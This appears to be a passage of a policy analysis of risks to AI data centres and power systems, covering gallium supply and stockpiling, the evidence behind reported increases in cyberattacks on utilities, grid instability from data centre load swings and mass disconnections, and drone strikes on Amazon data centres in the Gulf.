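An earlier estimate was nearly 200 times larger. In 2022, USGS experts calculated that losing just 30% of gallium supply could reduce American output by about $600 billion, according to *Mineral Monopoly*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The lower figure is much more credible because, according to the 2024 study, the older USGS method treated an industry's entire output as dependent on a mineral even when only a small part was, and its results depended heavily on an arbitrary assumption about minimum demand.

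It is still a poor guide to the risk for data centres. The model uses data from 2021 and 2022, before the AI build-out and the plans for 800-volt racks, and measures a year's loss across the whole economy. A missing converter could delay a rack worth millions of dollars, and the model cannot represent that delay.

The IEA's figures for damage are larger partly because they measure the value of production exposed to export controls. Its analysts say China's expanded rare earth controls of October 2025, which Beijing suspended for a year, could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. The actual loss would depend on how much of that production stopped and for how long.

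### Substitutes and new refineries

Data centre builders could easily pay more for gallium. Ninety tonnes at the 2025 American import price of $580 a kilogram would cost about $52 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the roughly $780 billion a year the IEA expects companies to invest in data centres. They could outbid almost any other buyer, including makers of phone chargers. The research firm Yole Group expects consumer and mobile products to make up over half of the market for gallium nitride power devices in 2030, according to Semiconductor Today.

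Engineers could also design around a shortage with silicon carbide or ordinary silicon, though the equipment would probably be larger and less efficient. But a new design takes time to test, so substitution would help more in a long shortage than a sudden one. Schnebele says many military uses have no effective substitute, which suggests armed forces would compete hard for whatever gallium remained.

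Companies have announced new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The Greek company Metlen won ministerial approval in May 2026 for a €300 million project, according to Procurement Resource, a price-data vendor. The US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste. The gallium market is so small that a few such plants could change it.

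Building them is slow and expensive, though. The IEA finds that refining projects outside the dominant country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Only one or two specialised suppliers provide the equipment for ultra-pure gallium. In the first half of 2026, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, largely because of the export controls. China also has about 700 tonnes of unused capacity. If Beijing lifted the controls, the European price could collapse and ruin a refinery whose owners had counted on the higher price.

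Diversifying refining can take a long time, even for rare earths, where governments have spent heavily. China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to fall to 70% by 2035 if every planned project opens on time. For the other minerals the IEA tracks, the leading refiner's average share rose from 70% to 72% between 2023 and 2025.

### Stockpiles and the "mineral security premium"

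Birol wants governments to prepare for disruptions now and diversify supply over the longer term. Stockpiles are the quickest remedy. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost all countries other than the dominant supplier a net total of less than $900 million a year. A year's worth of gallium for the United States would cost only about $11 million at 2025 prices. Buying the metal without driving up prices in a small market is harder than paying for it, but it is easier while China's ban is suspended.

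Diversifying supply costs more, and in the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (July 2026), Birol described the extra cost as a "mineral security premium" and "a form of economic insurance against major supply risks". His analysts recommend grants, guaranteed purchases, price floors and rules that require manufacturers to buy some of their minerals from outside the dominant country. They also want more attention paid to copper and zinc smelters, which recover several minor metals as by-products. Smelters' processing fees have collapsed, and the analysts warn that many smelters outside China could come under growing economic pressure if this continues.

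The IEA compared two kinds of subsidy for a typical rare earth refinery. Price support raised the refinery's annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and cost about $18 million a year, while an upfront grant raised it by 1.3 points and cost $3.5 million a year. The grant therefore raised returns almost three times as much per dollar. But a grant doesn't protect a refinery if prices collapse after it opens, and such a collapse is the main danger for a new gallium producer.

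The IEA suggests that governments, industry and consumers share the premium. Data centre companies would barely notice their part, but they buy finished equipment and rarely deal directly with gallium refiners. The cost would fall first on the makers of wafers and components, for whom the metal is a larger expense.

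## Cyberattacks and the stability of the power system

Cyberattacks on energy utilities tripled in four years and became more sophisticated because of AI, according to the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, which announced the agency's April 2025 report. The evidence for the tripling is much stronger than the evidence that AI played a part.

### Where the tripling comes from

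The full report charts weekly cyberattacks per energy organisation from 2020 to 2024. A typical gas or electricity utility faced more than 1,500 a week in 2024, a figure the IEA took from Check Point, a cybersecurity vendor. For 2020 the IEA used its own earlier work, which showed attacks rising from 499 a week that year to 1,101 in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Is the energy sector prepared for cyber breaches?* (2023) reproduced those earlier figures.

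In a note to its figures for early 2025, Check Point (2025) says it collects data from 150,000 connected networks and reports the attacks its products prevented. The 1,500 attacks are therefore mostly, and perhaps entirely, failed attempts. The note does not define what counts as one attack, so an automated probe may count as much as a serious attempt to break in. The number can rise because attackers make more attempts or because Check Point's products detect a larger share of them. Check Point also has a commercial interest in high figures, since it sells more when customers are worried.

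By this measure, energy companies are attacked about as often as the average organisation. Organisations across all sectors faced an average of 1,925 attacks a week in early 2025, while schools and universities faced 4,484. The all-sector average had risen 47% in a year, which implies about 1,310 in early 2024, and the energy figure for 2024 falls between the two all-sector averages.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause of the increase. Attacks on energy organisations multiplied by 2.2 between 2020 and 2022, and by only about 1.4 over the next two years. Roughly 60% of the increase therefore came before generative AI tools were in wide use, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. The IEA's *Cybersecurity* (2023) linked the high level of attacks in 2022 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In March 2026, when AI models were far more capable, Check Point (2026)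 counted 1,995 attacks a week across all sectors, 5% fewer than a year earlier.

AI may still affect the quality of attacks, which a weekly count can't measure. On this point, the 2025 report cites Google, which documented malicious actors using generative AI to research targets and avoid detection. This is good evidence that attackers use the tools, but weak evidence that they succeed more often. The report is more careful than the announcement, stating that attackers "can" exploit AI in these ways. The IEA was more cautious still in its plan of work for 2025 and 2026, writing that AI "may exacerbate" cyber risks in energy and that further analysis would depend on the views of member countries.

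### Attempts, break-ins and power cuts

One utility faces 1,500 attempted cyberattacks a week, or about 78,000 a year. Researchers at the University of Belgrade found only 119 reported incidents in the energy sector worldwide between 2022 and 2024, according to pv magazine's *All 2022–2024 cyberattacks on energy infrastructure at a glance* (2026). That is about 40 a year. Companies miss some break-ins and don't disclose others, so the true number is certainly higher. Even if they reported only one incident in a hundred, the worldwide total would be about 4,000 a year, far below the number of blocked attempts at a single utility.

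Most successful intrusions don't cause blackouts either. The IEA lists attacks that disabled the remote controls of wind farms, disrupted prepaid meters and exposed customers' bank details. These are costly (the average data breach in the energy sector cost $4.72 million in 2022), but the analysts judged that utilities had so far avoided major effects on their customers. Similarly, Dareen and Srivastava reported for Reuters in 2024 that Check Point's count of attacks on US utilities had risen by almost 70% in a year, to 1,162, but that none had crippled a utility.

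The first known blackout from a cyberattack happened in western Ukraine in 2015. It cut power to 225,000 people, and the utilities restored supply within hours. In 2021 a ransom attack disrupted the pipeline system that carries 40% to 45% of the fuel used in the eastern United States. The attackers had reached the company's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. A cyberattack can therefore interrupt supply even if the attackers never control physical equipment.

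The IEA also attributes a 2020 blackout in Mumbai to malware. That case is doubtful, because India's power minister later blamed human error.

### Why utilities are exposed

Power companies use ordinary information technology for email and billing, and operational technology to control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Engineers built many of the control systems decades ago, without cyberattacks in mind, according to Help Net Security's *The energy sector has no time to wait for the next cyberattack*. Manufacturers no longer support some of them, and newer security software may not run on them.

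These systems used to be isolated, which protected them. Companies have since connected them to office networks, because managers want live data and remote control. Every sensor and communication device on the grid is another possible way in for attackers, and so is every outside supplier with access to a utility's network. Replacing the old equipment is expensive and can interrupt supply, so companies put it off.

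Utilities also struggle to hire cybersecurity staff. According to the IEA, American power utilities offered them an average of $81,800 a year in 2021 and 2022, while finance and insurance companies offered more than $100,000. In one survey, 62% of respondents at utilities either did not believe their organisation had the skills and tools to protect itself or did not know. Small utilities are worse off because a security team costs them more relative to their size.

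Security regulations on operational technology also restrict how utilities share data and use AI models in live control systems. The IEA counts these restrictions among the barriers to wider adoption of AI, but they have a security benefit, because an AI tool with access to live controls would be another system to defend against attack.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The IEA calls AI a "force multiplier in both directions". That is true but does not settle which side gains more.

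The best recent evidence on how AI could help attackers concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

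A software company can send its customers a fix within days, but a utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install one, and its oldest equipment may have no fix at all. Old control systems already have many known flaws, so an AI model that got better at exploiting those flaws would make the systems less safe even if it found no new ones. To cause a blackout, however, attackers need to understand the particular plant or substation as well as break into its network, and it is unclear how much a general model helps with that.

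Defenders can use the same abilities first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before others had a comparable tool. The head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. AI can also detect intrusions faster and filter out fraudulent emails. Detection probably helps utilities more than bug-finding does, since a company can monitor its network for odd behaviour without changing the old equipment on it.

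A third use of AI is predictive maintenance, in which software looks for early signs of equipment failure so that crews can make repairs before a breakdown. In the United States, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers. The IEA reports that this has significantly reduced outages, but its source is C3.ai, which sells such software.

Attackers probably gain more than defenders where utilities depend on old equipment, and less where software is new and easy to update. Cyberattacks have caused too few power cuts so far to test this.

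### Cyberattacks compared with weather and equipment failure

Weather cuts power to far more people than cyberattacks do. For the 2025 World Energy Outlook, the IEA assembled a dataset of disruptions to critical energy infrastructure. In recent years, these disruptions affected supplies to more than 200 million households annually. Storms, floods and wildfires damage equipment or force it to shut down, and droughts reduce hydropower. About 85% of incidents affected transmission and distribution grids, because power lines are long and exposed.

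The Outlook's summary gives no separate share for cyberattacks, but an older IEA study, *Cyber resilience*, describes the disruptions they had caused until then as small compared with those from storms, equipment failure and operating errors. The Ukrainian blackout affected 225,000 people. Even if each person represented a separate household, that would be about a tenth of one per cent of the affected households the dataset records in a typical year.

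This comparison is limited because attackers, unlike storms, can choose their targets and timing. They can wait for the coldest week of winter or strike several utilities together, and experts told Dareen and Srivastava that a coordinated attack could be devastating. Past averages are a poor guide to such an event. But they do suggest that if a government could fund only one measure, it should prefer one that helps whatever the cause of an outage, such as spare equipment or practice in restarting a grid. Spares are especially valuable now because a utility that loses a large transformer may wait years for another.

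In war, explosives have done much more damage to power systems than malware has. Strikes on Ukraine's energy system tripled in a year and brought the grid close to collapse, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*.

### Data centres that swing and data centres that vanish

Data centres can also destabilise a grid without a cyberattack. Supply and demand on a power system have to match at every moment, and operators manage this partly because millions of small users rarely switch on or off together. The processors in an AI data centre work as one computer, so their demand rises and falls together as they alternate between intense calculation and exchanging data, which takes much less power.

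The IEA finds that an AI data centre's load can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. In one documented case, power demand from part of an AI training site rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Once running, a typical gas turbine derived from a jet engine can change its output by about 50% of its capacity per minute, so a 30-megawatt turbine would need around a minute and a half to increase its output by the same amount.

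If nothing absorbs the swings in a data centre's power demand, they can damage its equipment and disturb the voltage for neighbours on the grid. The risk grows with the size of the site. The agency has tracked 21 large AI data centres in the United States with planned capacities of 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, most of them near cities. Some grid operators have begun to limit how fast large users may change their demand.

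Operators can smooth the load with software, but this may mean running processors on useless work to keep consumption level. Storage wastes less electricity. Capacitors, which store small amounts of electricity, can handle changes over thousandths of a second, and batteries can handle longer ones. The IEA expects battery storage at data centres, beyond the short-term backup they already have, to grow from about 5 gigawatts in 2025 to between 20 and 25 gigawatts in 2030. About half would be in the United States.

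This is a plausible remedy, because the same batteries can support a flexible connection and provide paid services to the grid, which helps cover their cost. Supply is a weakness, however, because China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for this purpose, and has already put export controls on battery components.

A different problem arises when data centres disconnect from the grid all at once. A fault on a power line makes the voltage dip briefly, and data centres switch to backup power to protect their servers. The grid then suddenly has too much supply. In 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reviewed such an incident. After a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States in July 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts,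 more than a large nuclear reactor produces, disconnected almost simultaneously without warning the grid operators. Voltage and frequency rose, but operators kept both under control.

Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but they have much less experience with the sudden loss of big users. As data center clusters grow, a fault could disconnect several times more demand than it would today, and power plants might then shut down to prevent damage to their equipment.

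Backup batteries make it easy for a data centre to disconnect from the grid, so adding more won't necessarily prevent this. The IEA expects data centres' short-term backup capacity to grow by more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. How operators set the equipment matters more, particularly how deep a voltage dip it tolerates before disconnecting and whether sites reconnect gradually or all together. Changing those settings should be much cheaper than building power lines, though data centre owners may resist any change that exposes expensive servers to unstable voltage.

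### Drone strikes on data centres

The IEA's analysts probably had the Gulf in mind when they noted attacks on data centres in conflict zones. At the start of March 2026, during the war that set off the Middle East energy crisis, drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The company confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had caused physical damage, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

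Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the sites went offline and that banking and payment services failed. Amazon warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Later reports are less certain. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again that month, but Amazon did not confirm direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In April an unnamed source told the *Financial Times* that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations there. Pattanaik noted in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) that Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but had not named the company.

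Cloud companies usually guard against the loss of one building by keeping copies of data and software in others nearby. That works for a fire or a power cut, but not when drones hit two buildings in the same country. During the second disruption, Amazon helped customers move their work to other regions. This requires spare servers and power elsewhere, which are harder to find while memory chips are scarce and new sites wait years for a grid connection.
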